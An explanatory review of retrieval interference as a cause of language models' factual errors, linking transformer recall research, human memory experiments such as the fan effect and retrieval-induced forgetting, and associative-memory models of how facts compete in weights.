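# Retrieval interference as an explanation for language models' errors on facts they know

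## Having a fact and still answering wrongly

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions from what they retained in training, but some of their wrong answers concern facts they did retain. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, for the capital of Toledo District in southern Belize. Under some prompts the model answered Belmopan, the capital of Belize. Under others, which differed only in the sample questions placed before the real one, it correctly answered Punta Gorda.

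Retrieval interference is one explanation for why language models give wrong answers about facts they know. On this view, the question calls up the right fact along with others that fit almost as well, and the model answers with one of the others. Psychologists developed the idea to explain why people forget. A fact here is a link between a subject and an object through a relation. For example, the subject "Toledo District" is linked to the object "Punta Gorda" through the relation "has as its capital".

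### From weights to an answer

A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text better, and afterwards they stay fixed. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

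$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

A decoding method turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. If the right answer is a single token with a probability of 5% and a wrong one has 60%, greedy decoding will never produce the right answer, while sampling at a temperature of 1 will produce it about once in twenty tries. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about what the weights contain.

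A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights alone, and in-context information is what the prompt supplies. If the prompt states that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District, the model only has to copy the name. The sample questions in the PaLM 2-S experiment were about other subjects, so they showed the model the form of the answer without revealing the answer itself, and the model had to recall Punta Gorda from its weights.

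### Three steps of recall

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers), called a hidden state, which it updates at every layer. Each layer adds the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final hidden state at the last position.

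*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examined where in this process a fact enters. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with Seattle. They then added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which damaged the prediction, and restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones repaired it. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store the fact. They modelled these MLPs as an associative memory, in which the weights turn each subject's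 internal vector, its key, into an answer.

The three-step account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 and GPT-J, testing each model on about 1,200 prompts it had completed correctly.

1. The early MLPs build up the subject's representation. By the upper layers, the vector at the last token of the subject's name carries many associated attributes at once. Translated back into words, GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" yields Marvel, Ultron, armor, Tony and Stark, among others.
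2. Attention carries information to the last position. The relation arrives first: blocking the words outside the subject's name cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Information about the subject follows in the middle and upper layers, where blocking it cut the probability by up to 60%.
3. Attention in the upper layers reads out the attribute that fits the relation. Geva and colleagues saw this pattern of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

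Geva and colleagues themselves count only the relation's arrival as step two and treat the transfer from the subject as part of the readout.

The first step matters most for an explanation by interference. If a subject's vector carries dozens of attributes, wrong answers are present alongside the right one whenever the model recalls a fact, and success depends on the selection that follows. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) describe recall this way in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. The right completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on the year given in the prompt. It is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B, they ran pairs of such prompts with different years and moved the subject's hidden state from one year's run into the other's. The score of the first year's answer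 rose, the score of the second year's answer fell, and the scores of answers for other years hardly changed.

The details vary between models, and Geva and colleagues looked only at successful recall. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that attention in the earliest layers of small Qwen models contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. Researchers also disagree about where facts are stored. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer in which the vectors for the subjects held the facts and the MLP only selected among them.

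### Available and accessible

Psychologists found the same puzzle in people long before language models existed. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) read lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 high-school students. The name of a category came before each word or group of words that belonged to it, so students might hear "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half used sheets printed with the category names.

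The category names helped on all nine lists, though on one short list the gain was too small to be significant. They helped most on the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words, 19.8 more (126%) than students without them. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so the difference could not lie in what they had stored. When the students who had started with blank lines later received the names, they recalled more than before, though not as much as the students who had the names from the start.

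People can also guess words from a category name. On one 24-word list, students given the names wrote down an average of 3.1 more words, counting wrong ones, than students without them. Using published norms for how often people think of each word when they hear its category, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing would have made only 0.16 of those extra words correct, but the students given the names got 1.7 more words right.

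Tulving and Pearlstone called a memory available if it is in storage and accessible if a person can recall it under the conditions of the test. Accessibility therefore depends on the cue, which is whatever in the question can call up the stored item. A failure to recall shows only that this cue did not work. The item may be gone, or another cue may still retrieve it.

### Tests for a stored fact

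For language models, the word corresponding to "available" is "encoded". A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one test showing that it is in the weights, whether or not an ordinary question brings it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using ten tasks for each. One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group. Two of the tasks give the model the original Wikipedia text up to just before his name. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question placed after it. Other tasks have the model name the bassist without the text, name the band when given the bassist, or pick the answer from four options. A fact counts as encoded if most of a model's gradable responses are right on either of the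 two tasks that include the text. It counts as known only if most are right on all four of the open questions without the text. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro meet the first standard for nearly every fact but miss the second for many.

Researchers use five kinds of test, and each can mislead.

- Other prompts. The new prompt may contain a hint that the first one lacked. The kind of change matters as well: across 13 models, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording a question, while most models did worse when the question ran in the reverse direction.
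- Completion of the original text. The preceding sentences may narrow the possibilities so far that the model can infer the answer or guess it.
- Recognition, in which the model picks the answer from a list. With four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.
- Repeated sampling. A right answer among hundreds of samples may be luck, above all where few answers are plausible.
- Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's hidden states. A probe may respond to something that usually accompanies correct answers instead of to correctness.

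People can also fail to recognise a word they can still recall, so a failed recognition test does not prove that a memory is gone. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they could twice recall every pair without a mistake. When they were then shown the second word of each pair, they failed to recognise about 10% of them.

A probe can identify a correct answer that sampling fails to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and the full answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. A probe on the hidden states ranked "Volvo Buses" first. The two right and four wrong candidates formed eight right-wrong pairs. The right answer scored higher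 in three of these pairs by token probability and in all eight by the probe.

That result is less decisive than it looks, because a high score from a probe may mean that the model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not it is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates wrong answers that depend on a strong association with the subject from wrong answers that do not. Its example of the first kind is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city with which he has close ties. In LLaMA-3-8B, the hidden states behind such errors looked much like those behind correct answers. Detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on these errors and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the second kind, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Volvo probe had to rank rival answers to one question, which is harder, so this explanation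 is less likely there but not ruled out.

### Degrees of knowing

The Toledo example comes from SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a scheme by Gekhman and colleagues that combines two of these tests. For every question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers about the same relation. From each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then assigned the category based on the proportions of right answers. The shares in the table are for PaLM 2-S on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from the Wikidata database.

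| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | Founder of Science of Mind: always Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | Capital of Toledo District: Belmopan or Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | Scott McGrew's work: film director, actor, musician, and sometimes journalist, which is right | 17% |
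| Unknown | None right | None right | Location of Benedict: Louisiana, Texas and others, never Hubbard County | 36% |

The two outer categories are easier to interpret than the two inner ones. "Journalist" is a common occupation, and a model with no information about Scott McGrew could guess it once in 160 samples. The Unknown label describes only a model's output, not its weights. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues report questions for which 1,000 samples contained no right answer, although a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used the same scheme in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* to sort questions for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown ones for their main experiments. This gives cleaner measurements of learning and forgetting, but it excludes questions that a model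 answers inconsistently, where interference from a competing fact would be easiest to detect.

### What would count as interference

Interference occurs when retrieval fails or slows because other stored items match the same cue. A competitor is a stored fact that the cue activates besides the one asked for. An intrusion is a wrong answer that gives a competitor's content. Slowing is easy to time in people, but a transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so when a model answers directly, the nearest equivalent is a lower probability for the right answer.

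An error counts as retrieval interference only if the model holds both the fact it missed, by at least one of the tests above, and a competing fact. The wrong answer should be the content of the competing fact, and the competing fact must have caused the error. Weakening the competing fact should then bring back the right answer, as should adding a cue that fits only the missed fact, and strengthening the competing fact should make the error more frequent.

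The answer that Obama was born in Chicago meets only part of this standard. It rests on a real association, but Cheang and colleagues sorted errors without requiring that the model also hold the right answer, Honolulu. The Volvo question fits better, since the probe favours the right answer and "B58" clearly matches two products. Belmopan also looks like an intrusion, because PaLM 2-S could produce Punta Gorda, the capital of Toledo district, and Belmopan is the capital of Belize, the country Toledo is in. Yet a model that only weakly encodes Toledo's capital might sensibly guess the national capital, without any competition between memories. To distinguish interference from guessing, an experimenter would have to change how strongly the model associates Belize with Belmopan, leave what it holds about Toledo alone, and see whether the answer changes.

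## The interference view and its origin in human memory research

Psychologists have long run experiments in which they teach people one association, teach some of them a competing one as well, and compare how well the two groups recall the first. The interference view grew out of this work. In its strongest form, it holds that people seldom lose what they have learned and forget mostly because they retrieve competing associations instead. In *Interference theory*, a handbook chapter on the history of the idea, MacLeod judges that interference is probably the principal cause of forgetting and possibly the only one.

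### From decay to competition

Until the 1930s most psychologists attributed forgetting to decay, the idea that unused memories fade over time. In 1932 John McGeoch objected that time by itself explains nothing, and that a theory of forgetting has to name the events that cause it. He relied on an experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach (1924), in which two students lived in the laboratory, learned lists by day and by night, and tried to recall them after various intervals. They forgot much less when they slept through the interval than when they stayed awake. Since the same amount of time had passed, McGeoch attributed the difference to what happened during the waking hours. However, the experiment had only two subjects, and sleep may also help stabilize new memories.

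McGeoch blamed forgetting on response competition and poor cues. Experience ties several responses to one cue, and the encyclopedia article *Interference and Forgetting* explains his argument that retrieving one of them blocks the others. Even without a competing response, a change of surroundings can remove the stimulus that would have brought the memory back. McGeoch also assumed that learning a new response leaves the old one as strong as before. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the old memory remains available but becomes less accessible.

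The competing memory can come from later learning (retroactive interference) or earlier learning (proactive interference). Interference is usually strongest when the material is similar. In an experiment that MacLeod describes, Robinson (1920) had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three minutes on one of five activities. Recall of the first numbers was considerably worse after studying more four-digit numbers than after any of the other activities, which included multiplying four-digit numbers and reading prose.

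### Earlier lists and overloaded cues

McGeoch wrote mostly about interference from later learning, but in 1957 Benton Underwood argued that earlier learning causes more forgetting. Published estimates of how much people forget in a day varied widely, and he suspected that the lists subjects had learned earlier were the reason. He gathered studies in which people learned a list of nonsense syllables and recalled it 24 hours later, and he plotted their recall against the number of lists they had learned before it. Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference* puts recall at 70 to 80% for people who had learned only that list and at about 20% for people who had learned twenty others first. The studies differed in other ways too, but Greenberg and Underwood had found a similar decline within a single experiment in 1950.

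The effect also appears within seconds. Keppel and Underwood (1962) asked people to remember a few items while a distracting task kept them from rehearsing, and found that a single earlier item was enough to severely harm recall. Recall kept falling as the trials went on. According to Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012), Watkins and Watkins (1975) attributed this decline to growing proactive interference. Watkins and Watkins called the cause cue overload, meaning that the more items a cue is linked to, the less likely it is to bring back any one of them.

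An experiment by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) shows that this competition occurs at retrieval. They gave people four trials, each with the names of three games. The first three trials used outdoor games and the fourth used indoor games, a change that people did not notice on their own. People who weren't told about the change recalled the last three names poorly, as if all twelve games belonged to one set. Recall was better when the experimenters pointed out the change, even if they did so only after people had studied the names. A hint given that late cannot change what a person has stored, so it can only help by narrowing the search.

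### The fan effect

John Anderson measured competition among facts that people had learned perfectly, whereas list experiments measure how much people forget. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) reviews this work, which he began publishing in 1974. In the first experiment, people memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park." Each person and each location appeared in one, two or three sentences, and this number is called its fan. The subjects practised until they could answer every question of the form "Where are the lawyers?" They then saw the studied sentences mixed with new combinations of the same people and places, and pressed a key to show whether they had studied each one.

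Recognising a studied sentence took 1.17 seconds on average when its location had a fan of 1 and 1.25 seconds when the location had a fan of 3. When the person and the location both had a fan of 3, it took 1.36 seconds. Anderson attributed the few errors to haste, because subjects usually corrected themselves as soon as they had pressed the wrong key. The fan effect is therefore evidence that competitors delay retrieval, but by itself it does not show that they cause wrong answers.

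Anderson's explanation is that each concept in the sentence has a limited amount of activation to pass on, which it divides among the facts linked to it. ACT-R, the computer model of human thought that he went on to develop, expresses this in an equation, given here as in Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j\,(S - \ln \text{fan}_j)$$

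$A_i$ is the activation of fact $i$. Its base level $B_i$ is higher for facts that the person has used often and recently. Each cue $j$ in the question adds to the base level in proportion to the cue's weight $W_j$, but a cue with a larger fan adds less. $S$ is the strength of a link from a cue that belongs to only one fact.

Take $B = 0$, $S = 2$ and two cues, a person and a location, each with a weight of 0.5. If both have a fan of 1, then

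$$A = 0.5\,(2 - \ln 1) + 0.5\,(2 - \ln 1) = 2.00$$

and if both have a fan of 3, then

$$A = 0.5\,(2 - \ln 3) + 0.5\,(2 - \ln 3) \approx 0.90$$

In ACT-R, the time to retrieve a fact is proportional to $e^{-A}$, which triples from 0.135 to 0.406. With two equally weighted cues, retrieval time grows with the square root of the product of their fans, so raising only one fan to 3 would multiply it by about 1.7. The total times in the experiment rose far less because they also include reading the sentence and pressing the key. The equation also implies that, with $S = 2$, a cue with a fan of 8 or more would lower the activation of every fact attached to it, which makes little sense for a subject about whom people know hundreds of things.

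Later experiments showed that retrieval speed depends less on the number of competing facts than on their strength relative to the target. When Anderson compared facts that made up the same share of a subject's practice with a concept, for example three of six presentations, fan had little or no effect. People also took longer to recognise a fact they had studied four times if they had studied its one competitor eight times rather than twice.

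The effect extends to facts people learned outside the laboratory. Lewis and Anderson taught participants invented facts about famous figures, such as "Napoleon Bonaparte was from India." The more invented facts participants learned about a figure, the longer they took to confirm true facts they had known about that figure for years, such as "George Washington crossed the Delaware."

Taken at face value, this implies that experts should be the slowest to retrieve facts about their own subject, but Anderson found a case of the opposite. People confirmed that Ted Kennedy was a senator in 2.16 seconds but took 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh, although they presumably knew more facts about Kennedy. ACT-R can accommodate this through $B$, since people had encountered the fact about Kennedy far more often. The number of facts attached to a name is therefore a poor measure of interference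 unless the experimenter holds the strength of the target fact constant.

### Wrong names for familiar people

Parents who call one child by another's name make an error on something they know. Deffler, Fox and colleagues studied this kind of error in *All my children* (2016), which reports five studies of over 1,700 people. The wrong name usually came from the same social category as the right one. According to a summary of the results in The Conversation, people called family members by other family members' names and friends by other friends' names. People also mixed up similar-sounding names, such as Dan and Stan, more often, but this effect was smaller than that of social category.

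These errors resemble a language model's wrong answers more closely than slow key presses do, because the right name is in memory and the wrong one belongs to a closely related person or thing. The evidence is less conclusive, though. Much of it consists of people's own reports of past slips, and the experimenters did not strengthen or weaken a competing name to see whether the errors became more or less frequent.

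### Does retrieval suppress competitors?

Retrieval practice can be used to strengthen competitors deliberately. In *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) had 36 students study eight categories of six words, in pairs such as "Fruit Orange". (This is Michael Anderson, not the author of ACT-R.) The students then practised half the words from half the categories three times each, using prompts such as "Fruit Or__". Twenty minutes later, they saw each category name and wrote down every word they could remember from it.

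Participants recalled 73.6% of the words they had practised, 48.4% of the words from categories they had not practised at all, and only 37.5% of the unpractised words from practised categories. Practising some words in a category had made the others harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting.

Competition alone predicts a result of this kind. Many models of memory use a ratio rule, in which the chance of recalling an item depends on its share of the total strength attached to the cue:

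$$P(\text{Orange} \mid \text{Fruit}) = \frac{s_{\text{Orange}}}{\sum_k s_k}$$

If six fruits are equally strong in memory, each has one sixth of the total strength. Doubling the strength of three of them cuts the share of each of the others to one ninth, although those memories have not changed. But the rule also implies that recall of unpractised words should fall by at least as large a proportion in categories of uncommon examples, such as hickory for trees, as in categories of common ones. Instead, it fell by a larger proportion for common examples (from 56.0% to 40.3%, a loss of 28%) than for uncommon ones (from 41.0% to 34.7%, a loss of 15%).

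Anderson and colleagues concluded that the mind suppresses competitors while it searches for a target, and that it suppresses strong competitors most because they intrude most. Another experiment in the series tested unpractised words before practised ones, so that words already written down could not interfere with recall, but the loss remained. Other psychologists, including MacLeod, regard the evidence for suppression as inconclusive.

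Whichever account of suppression is right, strengthening a competitor does not always worsen recall. DaPolito (1966) taught people two responses to the same cue, one after the other. Presenting the earlier response three times instead of once raised its recall from 49% to 82%, but recall of the later response hardly changed, going from 30% to 32%.

### Is the old memory still there?

The claim that forgetting is a failure of retrieval is also disputed. Melton and Irwin (1940) had people learn one list and then practise a second for varying numbers of trials. With more practice on the second list, recall of the first got worse, but words from the second list intruded less often. If competition were the only cause, intrusions should have increased as recall got worse. Melton and Irwin therefore proposed that learning the second list also weakens memory of the first, a process they called unlearning.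 Barnes and Underwood (1959) found support for this by asking people for both responses to each cue, so that people did not have to choose between them. Recall of the older response still declined as people learned the newer one.

Eyewitness research found evidence that the old memory survives. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed people slides of a car at a stop sign or a yield sign and later asked a question that mentioned the wrong sign. Many then chose the wrong sign over the one they had seen. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) repeated the test with a new alternative in place of the suggested one, and the misleading question no longer impaired people's choices. People had kept the original memory, and the question misled them only when the suggested item was among the options.

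A recent experiment with the same logic had the opposite result. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Retrieval Competition*, taught 78 students two lists of pictures paired with verbs. Some pictures appeared in both lists with different verbs. For each picture, students then chose between two verbs from the same list, so the competing verb was never an option. They chose correctly for 75% of the first-list pairs whose picture reappeared in the second list and 81% of those whose picture did not. For the second list, shared pictures made students slower but not less accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that new learning can reorganise and weaken earlier associations, while earlier learning mainly makes later retrieval more effortful. They acknowledge that a picture could still remind students of its other verb, so their test reduces competition without eliminating it.

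Some researchers think that decay and interference both contribute to forgetting. Experimenters struggle to separate the effect of time from the effect of what happens during it, because nobody can keep a person's mind empty between learning and test. Wixted (2004) called the older textbook account, in which interference from earlier learning causes most forgetting, coherent but "ultimately incorrect".

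### Slower or less accurate?

Researchers also disagree about whether a high fan lowers people's final accuracy or only slows them down. To find out, they vary how long people have to retrieve a fact and plot accuracy against that time. Cao and colleagues summarise two such data sets. In an experiment by Schneider and Anderson (2012), accuracy rose more slowly for facts with a high fan but reached the same final level. In data from Wickelgren and Corbett (1977), the final level was lower for facts with a high fan.

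The difference matters for language models because a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers in which to retrieve a fact, much as a person with a deadline has a fixed amount of time. If competitors only slow retrieval, errors occur when the model runs out of layers, and more computation should remove them. A model can get more computation by generating intermediate text before its answer, which researchers call thinking. If competitors lower the accuracy that retrieval eventually reaches, some errors should remain however long the model thinks. This comparison assumes that layers and thinking help a model retrieve facts in the way that time helps a person.

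### What the view predicts for a language model

Some disputes about human memory do not apply to language models. When a model's weights are fixed, decay cannot explain why it misses a fact, and answering one question cannot suppress a competing memory in the weights. Unlearning is still possible whenever training continues.

The central prediction is that errors rise with the number of competitors and with their similarity to the target. A language model converts scores into probabilities by a version of the ratio rule, in which each candidate token's strength is $e$ raised to its score and its probability is its share of the total strength. Every added competitor therefore takes some probability from the right answer. Under greedy decoding, this causes an error only if a competitor scores higher than the right answer, which becomes more likely as competitors are added. If each has a 5%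 chance of outscoring the right answer, independently of the others, one competitor causes an error 5% of the time and ten cause one about 40% of the time. That chance should be higher for competitors that are similar to the target, and for facts that appeared much more often in training than the target did.

If interference causes the errors, the wrong answers should also be intrusions more often than plausible guesses of the right type would be. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a clear pattern of this kind for in-context information. Of 333 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave about a variable's current value, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. But intrusions should not be the only sign used to detect interference, because Melton and Irwin found that damage to a memory can grow while intrusions decline.

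Under the ACT-R equation, adding a more specific cue, meaning one with a smaller fan than the existing cues, should help retrieval. In the example above, a question supplies two cues with a fan of 3. If a third cue with a fan of 1 is added, each cue has a weight of one third, because the total weight is fixed. Activation rises from 0.90 to 1.27, and retrieval time falls by about 31%. A third cue with a fan of 3 would change nothing, and one with a larger fan would make retrieval worse. Lengthening a question should therefore help only if the added words fit the target better than they fit its competitors, as the words "indoor games" did.

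Finally, recognition can survive when recall fails. Heine (1914) found strong retroactive interference in recall but none in recognition, and Postman and Keppel (1977) found that proactive interference built up only in recall. The fan effect shows that interference can also affect recognition, especially when the wrong options recombine familiar parts. In Cao and colleagues' version for language models, a higher fan mostly made the models accept such recombinations, but they still recognised nearly all the facts they had studied. Performance on a recognition test therefore depends on the wrong options offered. If a model answers "Belmopan" when asked for the capital of Toledo District, removing Belmopan from a list of options should help it pick Punta Gorda more than removing any other plausible town would.

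## How stored facts can compete in a transformer's weights

The interference view assumes that facts stored in the same weights can interfere with one another's retrieval. The linear associative memory, the simplest mathematical model of such storage, shows how this could happen. Researchers proposed it in the early 1970s, and Meng and colleagues used it to describe the MLPs of GPT-2. In this model, a layer that stores two facts can return the content of one when the question is about the other, then return the correct content when the question contains a better cue.

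### Two facts in one matrix

Each fact pairs its subject's key $k$ with a vector $u$ for its answer. The layer is a matrix $W$, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, and it holds all its facts added together:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i k_i^\top$$

The strength $s_i$ is larger for facts that training has reinforced more. Each matrix $u_i k_i^\top$ maps an input to $u_i$ multiplied by the dot product of $k_i$ and the input. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

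A question supplies a query vector, and a candidate answer's score is the dot product of its vector with the layer's output. If the query is exactly the key of fact $j$, candidate $a$ scores

$$\text{score}(a) = s_j\,(u_a \cdot u_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)(u_a \cdot u_i)$$

The first term comes from the fact being asked about. The sum is leakage from all the other facts, each in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. If the answer vectors are orthogonal and no two facts share an answer, the right answer scores $s_j$, and the answer to another fact $i$ scores $s_i$ times the overlap between that fact's key and the query.

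Suppose A is a famous city in France and B is a less famous city in Italy. The fact about A has strength 3, and the fact about B has strength 2.

| Question about | Key overlap | Change | France scores | Italy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | None | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.8 | None | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | None | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.8 | A's strength cut to 2.4 | 1.92 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.8 | Better cue for B | 2.4 | 2.6 |

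With an overlap of 0.8, the layer places B in France even though the weights store the fact that B is in Italy. This meets the standard for retrieval interference, since weakening A's fact corrects the error. If France and Italy are the only candidates, Italy still has a probability of 40%, so sampling would often produce it. The layer does not make the reverse error of placing A in Italy, because A's fact is stronger. With these strengths, errors about B begin once the overlap exceeds two thirds.

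The better cue in the last row is B's distinguishing direction, which is the part of B's key left after subtracting its component along A's key, rescaled to length 1. This direction is orthogonal to A's key and has a dot product of 0.6 with B's. Adding half of it to the query therefore raises Italy by $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$ and leaves France unchanged. Adding half of A's key instead would raise France to 3.9 and Italy only to 2.8.

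Many weak overlaps can have the same effect as one strong one. Eight French cities of strength 3, each overlapping B's key by 0.1, would together give France the same score of 2.4.

### Why overlap need not cause errors

The example depends on adding facts without correcting for leakage. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a single step of gradient descent, the usual training method, produces exactly this sum if the training objective is simple enough. Real training takes many steps, and later steps can remove the leakage. If no key is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix maps every key exactly to its own answer. The keys of A and B meet this condition even at an overlap of 0.8. Ordinary language-model training moves toward such a matrix. Whenever the model assigns France too much probability for B,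 the update lowers France's score for B's key and raises Italy's.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that, under mild conditions, any MLP equals a sum over its stored examples, provided that overlaps are computed after whitening, a rescaling that removes the correlations among the keys. Because this holds for MLPs that answer every question correctly as well as for those that make mistakes, showing that a trained layer has the form of a sum does not help establish that interference causes its errors.

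Competition in a fully trained model must therefore have another cause. The layer may hold too many facts to keep them all distinct, or B may appear too rarely in the training text for training to correct the error. The question may also produce a query that differs from B's key.

### More features than dimensions

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say a network is using superposition when it represents more features, or properties of its input, than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network represented the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other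 three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear faintly present. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Networks can tolerate it when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals. Facts are rare in this sense, since a question usually concerns only one or two of the many subjects in a model's training data. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" which of their findings generalise to real networks.

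### How many facts fit

Nichani and colleagues proved that a $d \times d$ weight matrix can store close to $d^2$ facts, the number of weights it contains, if the facts' vectors are allowed to overlap. They gave every subject and every answer a random unit vector with $d$ entries. Two such vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative, so each unwanted fact shifts a given score up or down by about $1/d$. The contributions of $N$ facts largely cancel, leaving a typical leakage of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, that leakage is 0.1, while the right answer scores about 1. Orthogonal keys would allow only 1,000 facts. The proven capacity falls short of $d^2$ by logarithmic factors, partly because the right answer has to score higher than the largest leakage, not just the typical one.

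The proof requires each subject to have its own answer. If many subjects share an answer, as cities share a country, each adds or subtracts about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from that answer's score instead of $1/d$, and the capacity can fall as low as $d$. This kind of memory is therefore most vulnerable on questions with a few very common answers.

A nonlinear layer reduces the interference. The MLP that Nichani and colleagues constructed raises every overlap to a power, which shrinks small overlaps much more than large ones. In the two-city example, squaring the overlap turns 0.8 into 0.64 and lowers France's score for B from 2.4 to 1.92, so Italy scores higher. The MLP's capacity also grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. Nichani and colleagues trained both kinds of memory, measured the largest set of associations each could learn with at least 99% accuracy, and found that the capacities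 grew as predicted.

They also proved that no other method can do much better. A model trained on more facts than its weights can hold must lose some of them, and its errors about the lost facts are not retrieval failures. Avoiding overlap between the vectors takes many neurons. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built an MLP for orthogonal vectors that needs three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, or three million for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers.

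Later constructions drop the idealised assumption that the vectors are random. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that the size of the MLP needed to store a set of facts depends on how well separated the answer vectors are. Their measure of separation explained over 97% of the variation in this size, both for MLPs they constructed and for those trained by gradient descent. Similar answers therefore make facts harder to store, as similar subjects do.

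Garcia and colleagues, an overlapping team, analysed the margin, which is the right answer's score minus a competitor's. They split it into a signal from the fact itself and cross-talk from the others. For the question about B at an overlap of 0.8, the signal is 2, the cross-talk is −2.4 and the margin is −0.4. For evenly spread keys and answers, they proved that the smallest margin in an MLP of their design is at least

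$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ the width of the MLP, $d$ the dimension and $C$ a constant. If keys or answers cluster together, the second term grows.

Inside a transformer, an MLP needs more than a positive margin to recall facts reliably, because the query it receives from attention only approximates the key. Garcia and colleagues showed this with a task in which the relevant key appeared among irrelevant tokens. They trained MLPs of various widths to store the facts, froze them, and placed them after an attention layer. An MLP stored all its facts as soon as its smallest margin rose above zero, but the transformer answered reliably only when that margin was well above zero. Longer stretches of irrelevant tokens made the queries noisier.

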